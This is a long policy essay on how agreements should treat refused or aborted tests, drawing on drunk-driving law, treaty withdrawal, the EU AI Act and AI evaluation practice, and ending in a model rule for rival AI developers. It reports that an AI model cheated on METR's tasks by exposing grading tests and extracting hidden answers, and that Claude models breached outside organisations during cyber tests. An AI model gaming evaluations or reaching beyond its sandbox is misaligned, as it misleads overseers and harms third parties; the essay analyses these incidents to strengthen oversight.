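Some of the variation comes from record-keeping. Many states did not record a test request if the driver took the test and passed, which makes refusals look more common than they were. Namuswe and colleagues did not investigate why rates had changed, and they warn against relying on comparisons between states or years. State officials told them that refusals would stay high wherever the consequences of failing a test were worse than those of refusing one, which is an informal version of the condition R < d × S.

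The evidence mostly supports the officials. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, reports that drivers appear to refuse alcohol tests less often in states where the penalty for refusing is harsher than the penalty for failing. It also says no study has examined whether harsher refusal penalties reduce drunk-driving crashes, which is their ultimate purpose.

Zwicker, Hedlund and Northrup (2005), in *Breath Test Refusals in DWI Enforcement*, looked more closely at five states with above-average refusal rates. In Florida and Oklahoma, any guilty driver did better by refusing, because refusing carried lighter penalties than failing the test. In Louisiana, refusing helped drivers in court, because prosecutors struggled to get a conviction without a test result. But in Connecticut and Maryland, first offenders usually did better by taking the test, even if they were very drunk, and many refused anyway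 because they did not understand the penalties. Ross, Simon and colleagues (1995), in *Causes and Consequences of Implied Consent Test Refusal*, attributed refusals in Minnesota to a similar mixture of confusion, hostility to the police and an apparently rational weighing of the consequences. Birch's lawyers will read the penalty clause more carefully than a drunk driver would, so Birch should respond to incentives more reliably than these drivers did.

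Changes in the law are better evidence than differences between states, and Taiwan made several between 2007 and 2020. Drivers there could refuse a test by paying a fine if they had not been in a collision and showed no clear signs of drunkenness. *Drunk driving policies and breath test refusal in Taiwan* (2023) measured how the refusal rate changed with each reform. When the government raised only the penalties for drunk driving, refusals rose at once and stayed higher. When it raised the penalties for refusing, refusals could fall at once, but whether they stayed down depended on the penalty for drunk driving. The condition predicts both results. Something else that changed at the same time as a reform could have caused its apparent effect, but this would have to happen repeatedly to produce the whole pattern.

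Making refusal a crime has had less consistent effects. Ross and colleagues found that Minnesota's law, which applied to drivers who had recently lost their licences over alcohol, lowered refusals slightly and raised convictions. Zwicker and colleagues noted that no state with a significant rise in refusals between 1996 and 2001 had made refusal a crime. They thought Florida's new law against second refusals might help, but the state's recorded refusal rate had doubled by 2011. Laws of Florida's *Ch. 2025-121* (2025) made even a first refusal a misdemeanour.

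Drivers who refuse a breath test in New Hampshire lose their licences for six months, the same as those who take it and fail, according to The Pulse of NH's *NH/Maine News Briefs 4-17-2026* (2026). Refusing therefore adds nothing to the suspension and weakens the prosecution's case. Between 1 January and 11 March 2026, 494 of 658 arrested drivers refused, according to the City of Rochester's *75% of impaired drivers refused test in 2026* (2026). The suspension for refusing will rise to nine months in January 2027, which will provide another test of whether a harsher penalty reduces refusals. The original bill proposed a year, according to NHPR's *Refusing a breathalyzer test in NH will bring a longer license suspension* (2026).

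A nine-month suspension for refusing may be too short. A first conviction brings a $500 fine and at least nine months without a licence. Ignoring the fine, and assuming that the suspensions add up, a guilty driver who refuses loses his licence for three extra months but has a better chance of avoiding the nine months for a conviction. He is still better off refusing if it lowers his chance of conviction by more than about 33 percentage points.

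The largest fall in refusals came from a policy that made refusing useless. In Montgomery County, Texas, police began asking judges for warrants to take blood from drivers who refused. The refusal rate fell from 50% to as low as 10% in 2010, according to NHTSA. On one typical weekend, 12 drivers refused, and blood tests put all of them well over the limit. The police had already arrested them on suspicion, so this does not show that drivers who refuse are usually drunk. A driver who refuses and is tested anyway faces both R and the expected loss from the test, so even a small R is enough to make refusing worse than taking the test. But no judge could order a similar test of Birch's model if Birch's government objected.

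The US Supreme Court has also tied the penalty for refusing a test to how much the test reveals. In *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), the Court let states make it a crime to refuse a breath test but not a warrantless blood test, partly because the government keeps the blood sample, which contains information besides the driver's alcohol level. Similarly, Alder can more easily justify a harsh penalty for refusing a test that releases only a pass or a fail than for refusing an inspection of Birch's software.

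### Deposits that a party loses by aborting

A version of this problem arises in multi-party computation, where several parties compute a result from inputs they keep private from each other. With only two parties, no protocol can guarantee in general that the first to get the result will let the other have it. Cryptographers have therefore tried fining parties that stop early. *Constant-Round Linear-Broadcast Secure Computation with Penalties* (2022) traces the idea to lottery protocols on Bitcoin, in which a party that aborts after learning the outcome has to pay all the others.

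*Instantaneous Decentralized Poker* (2017) describes a version for two parties:

1. The computation splits the result into two shares that mean nothing separately. Each party receives one share and a fingerprint of both.
2. Each party pays the same deposit into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. If only one deposit arrives in time, its owner can take it back.
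3. Each party recovers its deposit by publishing its share, which the contract checks against the fingerprint.

In such schemes, an honest party can collect the deposit of a party that never publishes. If Alder published first, Birch could combine the shares, see a score of 61 and stay silent, losing its deposit. This is an informed abort, so the deposit would have to be at least S.

Deposits also cost honest parties money. *Cryptographic and Financial Fairness* (2022) estimates that money locked up during a long protocol can lose up to 0.49% of its value, or $490,000 on a $100 million deposit. Accidents could cost more, because under the contract a company forfeits its deposit whenever it misses a deadline, whether its processor broke or it chose to stop. At a 1% failure rate with no reruns, an honest company would lose an average of $1 million per test.

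There is little evidence about how people behave when they have real deposits at stake in these protocols. The security arguments generally assume that a party cares about the money and that the deposit is large enough. A company with a model worth several billion dollars might accept losing $100 million to keep a bad score secret, and a government might not care about the money at all.

### Leaving the agreement

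Birch could also avoid a test by leaving the agreement. If it commits a violation, it can then choose the smallest of three losses: the expected loss from taking the test, the penalty for refusing it and the loss from leaving. If Birch would lose little by leaving, the other two hardly matter.

Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a country leave if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The country must give the other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice and describe the events. The treaty gives nobody the power to reject the notice.

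North Korea gave notice of its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 March 1993, during the dispute over special inspections. The Security Council called on it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. On 11 June, after talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its notice one day before it was due to take effect. On 10 January 2003 it ended the suspension and said its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that only one day of the notice period remained. Article X does not provide for suspending a notice, and the other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid. A drafter can prevent this by stating that a party that suspends its notice must serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

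By 2003 North Korea had little to lose by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and its partners had promised it fuel oil in return for freezing its reactors, but stopped the shipments in late 2002 after accusing it of running a secret enrichment programme. The Security Council did not impose sanctions until 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then a bomb. If an accuser withdraws every benefit as soon as it becomes suspicious, it can no longer deter the accused state from leaving by threatening to withdraw them.

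Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that leaves a treaty no longer has to perform it, but leaving does not affect rights and obligations the treaty had already created. Unless the treaty says otherwise, the country remains responsible for breaches it committed as a member. Those breaches are harder to prove after it leaves, because the duty to admit inspectors usually ends then. The standard IAEA safeguards agreement, for example, lasts only as long as the country belongs to the NPT.

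The Security Council tried to close this gap in 2009 with resolution 1887. The Council affirmed that a country remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving the NPT, and promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. It also asked countries that export nuclear equipment to write conditions into their sales. The table shows which duties can still apply after a country leaves the treaty.

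| Duty after leaving | Where it comes from | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Answering for earlier breaches | Article 70, affirmed by resolution 1887 | Inspectors may no longer have access to the evidence |
| Returning nuclear equipment and material that others supplied | A condition in the sale, which resolution 1887 encourages | The supplier may have left the condition out, or be unable to collect |
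| Accepting inspection of supplied equipment and material | A condition in the sale, which resolution 1887 urges | It does not cover what the country built for itself |
| Following orders from the Security Council | A binding resolution, such as resolution 1718 on North Korea | A permanent member can veto the order or its enforcement |

After North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, the Council adopted Resolution 1718, which ordered the country to act in accordance with the NPT and its safeguards agreement, even though it had announced its departure from the treaty. In principle, a Council order is the strongest of the four, because it does not depend on anything the country agreed to when it joined or bought a reactor. But North Korea has not complied, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions against it. The veto would be a greater obstacle in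 an AI agreement between the United States and China, since each could block any Council order against itself.

Voluntary arrangements are weaker still. A party that never promised to take a test breaks no obligation by withdrawing, so there is no obligation for Article 70 to preserve. Russia relied on this argument in 2019 when it said that sharing its monitoring data was voluntary. The export conditions have a similar weakness, because the Council only "encourages" or "urges" suppliers to adopt them, and a supplier competing for a sale may leave them out. A domestic regulator can impose penalties that a company cannot escape by withdrawing, such as the European Union's fines on AI developers, but no regulator has that power over two rival states.

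Anti-doping rules in sport handle withdrawal better. Under the 2021 code, an athlete who retires while a doping case is under way still has to face it. An elite athlete who retires while in a testing pool must give six months' notice and be available for testing before competing again. These rules work because athletes usually want something that the sport controls, such as their past results or the chance to return. Alder and Birch could gain similar leverage over each other by leaving their deposits with a neutral party until every test requested before a notice of withdrawal has produced a result. Penalizing a company for leaving would then not require a Security Council vote.

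## How AI evaluations now treat refusals and missing results

The European Union can already fine an AI developer for refusing a test, whatever the test would have found. Elsewhere, independent testing of advanced models mostly depends on contracts and goodwill, and readers of the published results often can't tell whether any are missing.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Commission enforces those duties through its AI Office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that its powers escalate, starting with requests for documents. *Article 91*, in the Commission's online edition of the act, lets the Commission request the documentation a company must keep and any other information it needs to judge whether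 the company is complying. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for misleading or incomplete answers.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model if the information gathered under Article 91 is not enough to assess compliance, or if the office is investigating large-scale risks from the most powerful models. The Commission can then request access through an API (a way for one program to query another) or by other means, including source code. It may appoint independent experts to run the tests.

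The European Commission's *Article 101* sets fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It lists failing to supply information and failing to give access to a model separately from breaking the act's other rules, so refusal is a breach in itself. The Commission does not have to show that the model is dangerous, and nothing in these three articles requires it to presume that it is.

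The maximum fine is the same for refusing access as for breaking the main rules. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million for either. If the Commission imposed the maximum for both, a violator would gain nothing by refusing, much as an athlete gains nothing by refusing a doping test. But each fine must reflect the gravity and duration of the offence, so the Commission might fine a company less for withholding a model than for releasing an unsafe one.

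In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam argues that an order to stop using a system until someone proves it compliant could hurt more than a fine. Such an order would work much like a presumption of noncompliance, because the company would have to prove that it complies.

The Commission can impose a fine only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company whose processor broke by accident should therefore not be fined, though one that neglected its equipment might be.

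### What counts as giving access

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out more specific rules of procedure. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means and the deadline, and it may set a minimum speed and capacity. Access can extend to the model's weights and the machines that run it. The company must also ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A connection too slow to finish the test could therefore count as a failure to give access, even if the company never refused.

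The Commission may also require the company to switch off any logging that would record the tests. This makes it harder for the company to learn the tasks or predict the score, so a decision to abort would be less informed by the likely result. It also removes records that could explain a crash, so the Commission would have to keep its own.

A document that arrives in an unusable form counts as not received, but the Commission must tell the sender and allow a reasonable time to fix it. A company can also ask for a longer deadline if it gives reasons before the current one expires. The regulation has no similar rule for a live test that crashes halfway, so a company in Birch's position would have to rely on the requirement that the Commission show intent or negligence.

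Neither Article 92 nor the regulation lists trade secrets as a ground for refusing access. The regulation protects them by limiting who else may see the material. If a company does not substantiate its claim of secrecy in time, the Commission may treat the material as not secret. A company can object that an appointed expert lacks independence, but the regulation contains no provision that an objection suspends the deadline for access.

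Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can act before opening proceedings, and can even keep a model off the market, if it makes a prima facie finding that the company has infringed the act. Refusing access could arguably count as the infringement. The Commission would still need grounds for thinking that serious damage was likely, and the refusal alone would be weak evidence of that.

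### The first requests for information

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which was a Saturday.)

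One set of the Commission's requests covered security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The other, according to Mondaq, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission thus responded to their silence with a formal question, without taking a view on what they might be hiding.

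Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The title could mislead a company because, according to Mondaq, nobody has to answer a "simple" request under the separate rules for some AI systems. Article 91 has no such exception. Providers of general-purpose models "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 provides for a fine if they don't.

In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had hacked outside organisations during tests. *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (The Indian Express) says both companies had briefed the Commission before the incidents became public. Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the companies also voluntarily handed over documents,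 which the AI Office judged insufficient. Her outlet had not verified the Euronews report, and the Commission has not named the companies.

If the report is right, the shortcomings of those documents alone still don't allow the AI Office to test the models. Insufficient information is a ground for testing only if it was gathered under Article 91, and the companies had volunteered those documents. Inadequate answers to the formal requests would meet that condition.

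There is also a dispute about whether the act applies to these incidents. Constantin reports that lawyers think its research exemption covers testing. If so, a company could decline to explain a test it had stopped before release without breaching any duty, and the Commission, like Alder, could only draw inferences from the silence.

As of early December 2026, no fine for refusing or decision demanding access to a model appears to have become public. The written powers are clear enough, but their effect on a developer with something to hide is unknown.

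### Voluntary tests and the right to publish

Until August, the Commission had to rely on AI companies to offer access to their models. In May 2026, OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos after four or five meetings about the model, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, its spokesman avoided the question.

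Anthropic did not refuse anything if the Commission never asked, and it had no duty to agree to a request. A refusal would also have been weak evidence of concealment, because Anthropic was letting the British government's AI Security Institute test the same model. The Institute is one of the most experienced government testers, so a company hiding a dangerous result would be unlikely to let it test the model while refusing the Commission.

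Few of the terms of such agreements with governments are public. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on access to major new models before and after release. The announcement did not include the agreements, and it did not explain what would happen if a company stopped a test or whether the institute could publish a result over a company's objection.

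Outside evaluators have disclosed somewhat more. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and it says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But it acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR tested an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, under the same arrangement.

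When a developer can block publication, the absence of a report is hard to interpret. If METR published nothing about OpenAI's next model, readers could not tell whether METR had never tested it, had found nothing worth reporting, or had found something that OpenAI would not let it say. Unravelling fails here because the reader doesn't know that a result exists. The simplest remedy would be to always let the evaluator publish that a test began, when it began, whether it finished, and who ended it. These facts would not normally reveal a trade secret.

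In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator working inside a company could notice tests that the company started and quietly dropped, which a visitor would never hear about. METR had argued in June that an ordinary evaluation before release cannot establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because that requires deep access to internal systems. How much the pledges add will depend on the contracts, especially on whether they allow an embedded evaluator who loses access to tell the public.

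### Withheld scores on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of selective results comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models by quality rather than safety. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) draws on several datasets from Chatbot Arena, covering 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4.

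Picking the best of several scores raises the result even if no version is better than the others. If the scores of a company's versions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten will on average be about 31 points above the typical version, and the best of 27 about 40 points above it. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten versions added about 100 points. On a bell curve, a gain that large requires a standard deviation of about 65 points, so the simulated versions must have differed a good deal. Singh and colleagues also entered private versions of their own models to measure the effect on the real site.

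The operators replied that the analysis contained errors. They said that any company could submit more models, so those that submitted fewer were not treated unfairly, and that it made no sense to publish scores for unreleased models that nobody else could try. The last point has some merit for users, who only want to know about products they can use, but it does not answer the statistical objection. To judge how much of the winner's score was luck, a reader needs to know how many versions the company tried. Votes cast after release would gradually correct a lucky score, but they would not correct a company's choice of a version that happens to please these particular voters.

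Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution about the simulation, but it matters less for the count of Meta's versions, which the operators could have checked against their own records.

The organisers also caused some of the missing results. Singh and colleagues found that the organisers had silently retired 205 of the 243 public models, though their official list of retired models contained 47. The providers had not withdrawn these models, so a reader who took the gap as a bad sign would have wrongly blamed the providers.

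Singh and colleagues recommend that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. The same reasoning supports counting Birch's first completed run whatever its score. Unlike the Arena's readers, Alder takes part in every test, so it will at least know when a result is missing. It would lose that advantage if Birch could rehearse on Alder's tasks and then choose which version of its model to submit.

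### One evaluation, three estimates

An evaluation can also finish but produce results that the evaluator can't use. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its draft answers to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

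METR had to decide what to do with these runs, and calculated the result in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

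If an agreement banned models with a time horizon above 24 hours, the same model would comply under METR's usual method and break the limit under the other two. The companies could bring this about without faking a crash, by leaving the treatment of invalid runs open and arguing about it after seeing the numbers.

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four runs are discarded and 70% if they count as successes. Discarding the runs is neutral only if the model cheats equally often on tasks of every kind. In METR's case, discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which is why the interval is so wide.

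Counting cheating as failure is strict on a developer that wants a high score but lenient on one that wants the lowest possible score, as Birch does under a limit on dangerous abilities. Alder should be especially wary of this in a test of cyberattack skills, where breaking into the grading system is a fair demonstration of the skill under test. METR also notes that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so the party that writes them has some control over how many runs are invalid.

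METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a sensible way for partners to handle an unreliable measurement, but it would not work between rivals like Alder and Birch, because Alder would have little reason to accept Birch's own scores as a substitute.

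### A halt for safety

Evaluators sometimes have to stop a test because it is hurting someone. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Help Net Security reports that a misconfiguration had left test environments connected to the internet. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations that month and later resumed them.

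The halt looks innocent. The danger was real, and Anthropic itself made it public. The halt covered the kind of test that had gone wrong, and it was temporary. A developer trying to avoid a bad result would probably have chosen an excuse that drew less attention than announcing that its models had broken into three organisations.

However, a halt can be informative even when the motive for it is innocent. Suppose 30% of models above Alder and Birch's threshold would reach a real system during a badly isolated test and force a halt, against 3% of models below it. Such a halt would raise Alder's estimate of the probability of a violation from 10% to 53%, even if everyone agreed that Birch was right to stop. The evidence comes entirely from the event that caused the halt, so Alder should ask for a record of what the model did. Alder should not treat acceptance of the excuse as a finding that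 the model is safe.

The same case shows the problem with accepting danger as an excuse when an agreement limits dangerous models. The more capable Birch's model is, the stronger Birch's grounds for refusing to test it, so if the agreement excused every safety halt, the worst violators would have the strongest defence. The agreement can excuse a halt and still require a result, which means Birch would have to fix the isolation and run the test again.

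### What the proposals for international agreements say

The proposals for AI treaties focus much more on detecting violations than on what happens when a party prevents detection. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes furthest in addressing those consequences, but it doesn't expressly make refusal a violation, so the legal position on refusal is less certain than under the AI Act.

In practice, their rule that operators must power off AI chips in cases of doubt may matter more than the missing sentence. Nobody has to prove intent or negligence, so the rule applies equally to a refusal, a withdrawal and a broken processor. It seems harsh on honest operators, but how much it hurts them depends on how long the doubt lasts.

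Suppose a shutdown costs Birch $10 million a day. If an honest crash takes two days to resolve and 1% of Birch's quarterly tests crash, the rule costs Birch an average of $800,000 a year. A violator that refuses a retest loses $80 million in eight days and $900 million in three months. In the earlier example, $80 million was enough to make refusing unattractive. An automatic pause therefore costs an innocent party little if it can end the pause by taking another test. The pause does not help a party with a real secret that no available test protects. It also works only if the technical body knows about the chips and their owner obeys the order to switch them off.

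The partial penalties in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* would work well for repeated aborts. Even if no single crash justifies a finding against Birch, a charge that grows with each unexplained crash would make it expensive to stop test after test. But an honest operator with bad luck would also pay the charge, unless it could get a refund after a successful rerun.

*How to Catch a GPU* leaves the choice of penalties open, which is reasonable in a survey of technical methods. An actual agreement has to specify them, because a party that expects no consequence for aborting a check can defeat even a perfect detector by not letting it run.

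The enclave trials are even further from a rule that would work between rivals. Both the Google DeepMind pilot and the earlier British trial with Anthropic gave each side a veto, but all the participants wanted the tests to succeed, so nobody had to decide how to treat a veto. If Alder and Birch could veto tests without consequence, either company could end any test it expected to go badly.

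## Drafting a rule for a joint AI evaluation between rivals

No report on an enclave trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe how a stopped run was handled, so Alder and Birch have no precedent to copy. Trask and colleagues mention that the party hosting the enclave can switch it off, but they don't say whether anyone did, whether any run crashed, or who would have approved a second attempt. Google DeepMind's own account, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), explains how the model and the prompts stay private but doesn't mention stops.

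Outsiders would have struggled to notice a missing result. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the evaluator AVERI alone decrypted and graded its run, then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. The partners' announcement is the only reason outsiders know that the run finished.

The British trial with Anthropic was too small to test a rule about stops. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data. The whole process took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds to move the data and compute the result. At Meta's failure rate, a single GPU would fail in about one of every 2.6 million 71-second runs. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial used public assets, so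 neither side had a secret to protect or a bad score to hide.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for parties that don't trust each other, which is closer to Alder and Birch's situation. The enclave publishes each result in a public log, tied to fingerprints of the model and the test. But the researchers assume that network attackers will not try to block the service, and they describe no log entry for a run that ends without a result. The American standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations that will inform voluntary standards. Those standards could require a log entry for such runs.

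### A model rule

The rule below is an original illustration that no company or government has proposed or adopted. In this example, Alder's next test needs 64 GPUs for three days and catches 80% of models over the threshold. The penalty for an exposed violation is $100 million, and each company has deposited that sum with a neutral party. Birch loses $10 million for each day its model is switched off.

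1. Start and end. Birch's duty begins when Alder requests a quarterly test, and Birch must load the model within seven days. The duty ends when a run finishes or the panel in clause 7 releases Birch. Leaving the agreement or retiring the model does not end it.
2. Stops for safety. Either company may stop a run to protect people or outside systems. It must tell the panel within an hour and name a date for a safe rerun, no more than 14 days away. If the model caused the danger, Birch switches the model off until a rerun finishes.
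3. Evidence. Every ten minutes, the enclave sends the panel a signed record of its progress. After a stop, the machine's owner leaves the machine untouched for 72 hours and gives the panel its power, network and account logs. Before each test, Birch also gives the panel a sealed file containing its own latest score for the model. The panel opens the file only if it has to consider a breach.
4. Reruns. After a stop, the companies repeat the test up to twice with the same model, each time on a machine with a different owner. The first run to finish counts.
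5. Reasons. A company that refuses or stops a run gives its reasons within 48 hours. It may correct a technical explanation later, but it may not add a new objection.
6. Other access. A company that withholds something the test needs must offer a substitute by the same deadline. The panel accepts a substitute that would catch at least 70% of models over the threshold.
7. Decisions. A panel of three decides by majority. Each company picks one member from a list that both approved in advance, and the third comes from the same list by lot. The enclave sends its score to the panel, which releases it to both companies at once.
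8. Proof. The panel finds a breach of the access duty if a breach is more likely than not, but a single unexplained stop is never enough. It finds the model over the threshold only if the evidence as a whole makes this at least 95% likely.
9. Consequences. The panel records one of three grades, as follows. If Alder stopped the run, the charge for breaching the access duty falls on Alder.

| Grade | When the panel records it | What follows |
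|---|---|---|
| No result | A run ended without a score, for any reason | Reruns; if none has finished after ten days, Birch switches the model off until one does |
| Access duty breached | Birch refused or deliberately stopped a run without a permitted reason or an adequate substitute | Birch loses $80 million, or $100 million if it could have known the score, and the model stays off |
| Adverse inference on the threshold | The breach and the other evidence together meet the 95% standard | Birch pays the rest of the $100 million and must treat the model as over the threshold |

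### Where a drafter might choose differently

Each clause has a serious alternative.

| Clause | Main alternative | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end | The duty ends after three attempts | A company with a fault nobody can find is not bound indefinitely |
| Stops for safety | Either company may veto any run, as in the trials | Secrets are safer, and nobody has to argue about motives |
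| Evidence | Wipe the machine at shutdown | Less of the model or the tasks can leak |
| Reruns | Resume from the last saved state | The companies lose minutes instead of days |
| Reasons | Wait for the engineers' report | Some faults take weeks to diagnose |
| Other access | Accept no substitutes | Birch cannot steer Alder towards an easier test |
| Decisions | Each company judges for itself | Rivals may not trust any panel |
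| Proof | Find the model over the threshold if that is more likely than not | Waiting for near certainty is risky if the model is dangerous |
| Consequences | Switch the model off at the first stop | A dangerous model does not run for another ten days |

New START shows why the safety clause needs dates. DFNC's *Temporary Measures* quotes the treaty's clause letting a party temporarily exempt facilities "in exceptional cases". Meduza's *Russia suspends inspections stipulated in New START arms control treaty* (2022) reported that when Russia used this clause in August 2022, its foreign ministry promised to resume inspections once the outstanding problems had been resolved. The promise gave no date, so the exemption never clearly expired.

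Preserving evidence conflicts with the way enclaves protect secrets. The chip destroys the key to the enclave's memory when the enclave stops, and in the British trial the software also removed whatever remained, so the panel has to receive its records during the run. The trial gave both sides a shared log of every action in the project, which could be a model for those records.

In the Google pilot, a developer can black out parts of its code if those parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Software checks the hidden parts against this list, so Alder could accept code it cannot read. Alder may need protection too. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods are particularly poor at keeping evaluators' secrets. The pilot's procedure lets each side load a mock version of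 its model or tasks for the other to practise with. A full rehearsal with mock versions would also expose many software faults before a real run.

The panel should be independent of both companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention (text published by the Federation of American Scientists) bars nationals of the accusing and accused states from a challenge inspection team. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage, the head of AVERI, has raised the idea of letting audited companies pay the auditor but not choose it. Alder and Birch could pay equal amounts into a fund for the panel before any dispute arises.

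The hardest choice is when to switch the model off. An honest company running this test every quarter would average 0.35 accidental stops a year. If a rerun takes a day to prepare and three days to run, an immediate shutdown would cost the company about $14 million a year. Ten days' grace would leave time for both reruns, so the company would have to switch the model off only if all three runs failed, and its average cost would fall to about $100,000. However, a model over the threshold may then be running for ten more days. Two companies that feared a catastrophe within days should choose the immediate shutdown despite the cost.

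### Why "no result" is not a pass

Unlike a pass, a missing result isn't always evidence. If Alder thinks there is a 10% chance that Birch's model is over the threshold, a pass on a test that catches 80% of such models lowers this to about 2%. If Birch instead stops the run with no idea of its score, the estimate stays at 10%. But if every company over the threshold knows it is and stops its run, a missing result raises the estimate to 56%.

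Recording a missing result as a pass would also let any violator pass simply by blaming a processor. Recording it as a fail would be wrong too, since almost 9% of compliant companies would fail by accident at the first attempt.

The wording also matters to customers and ministers outside the agreement. If they see an empty space beside Birch's name, they may assume that nothing is wrong, as many players in the experiment by Jin and colleagues did when they saw a blank report. In its reporting advice, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asks evaluators to describe each evaluation separately. Alder and Birch should go further and list every attempt, including when it started, when it ended and who ended it, even if a later run succeeds. An earlier pass should lapse once the ten days are over, or Birch could rely on an old result for as long as no new one arrived.

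### What two reruns achieve

At Meta's failure rate, a three-day run on 64 GPUs has an 8.7% chance, q, of failing by accident. If failures are independent, the chance that every attempt fails by accident is q² for two attempts and q³ for three. In the silence model, the share of tests without a result is the square root of the accidental failure rate, so with one rerun it is √(q²) = q.

| Attempts allowed | All fail by accident | Tests without a result in the silence model | Chance that a company without a result is over the threshold, if 10% are and all of them stop every run |
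|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 30% | 56% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 9% | 94% |
| 3 | 0.07% | 2.6% | 99% |

These figures are the reason clause 8 forbids a finding based on a single stop. Under the silence model, about 71% of missing results are deliberate when there is only one attempt. A panel using a "more likely than not" standard would therefore rule against every company with a missing result, including the 29% whose machines had really broken.

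The table depends on two assumptions, one of which is that failures are independent. Suppose instead that 1% of tests have a fault that crashes every run, such as a software bug that appears only with that model. The share without a result after three attempts then rises from 2.6% to about 10%, and the 99% in the last column falls to 91%, below the standard in clause 8. More reruns would barely help because the fault would crash those too, so the panel would need a control run with a harmless model.

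The other assumption is that companies can see or predict their scores before deciding whether to abort. If none could, the only missing results would be the accidents in the second column.

The silence model also leaves out fixed penalties. Under this agreement, a score of 51 costs a company $100 million and a score of 49 costs it nothing. A company that knows it is over the threshold may therefore stop all three runs, however bad that looks. Reruns remove its excuse, but only the charge and the shutdown give it less reason to stop the runs.

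### A power cut on the first day

Six hours into the run, the machine loses power. The owner's logs show that the whole row of machines went down at the same moment, and the grid operator confirms a fault in the district. The panel records "no result", the companies repeat the test elsewhere, and Birch pays nothing.

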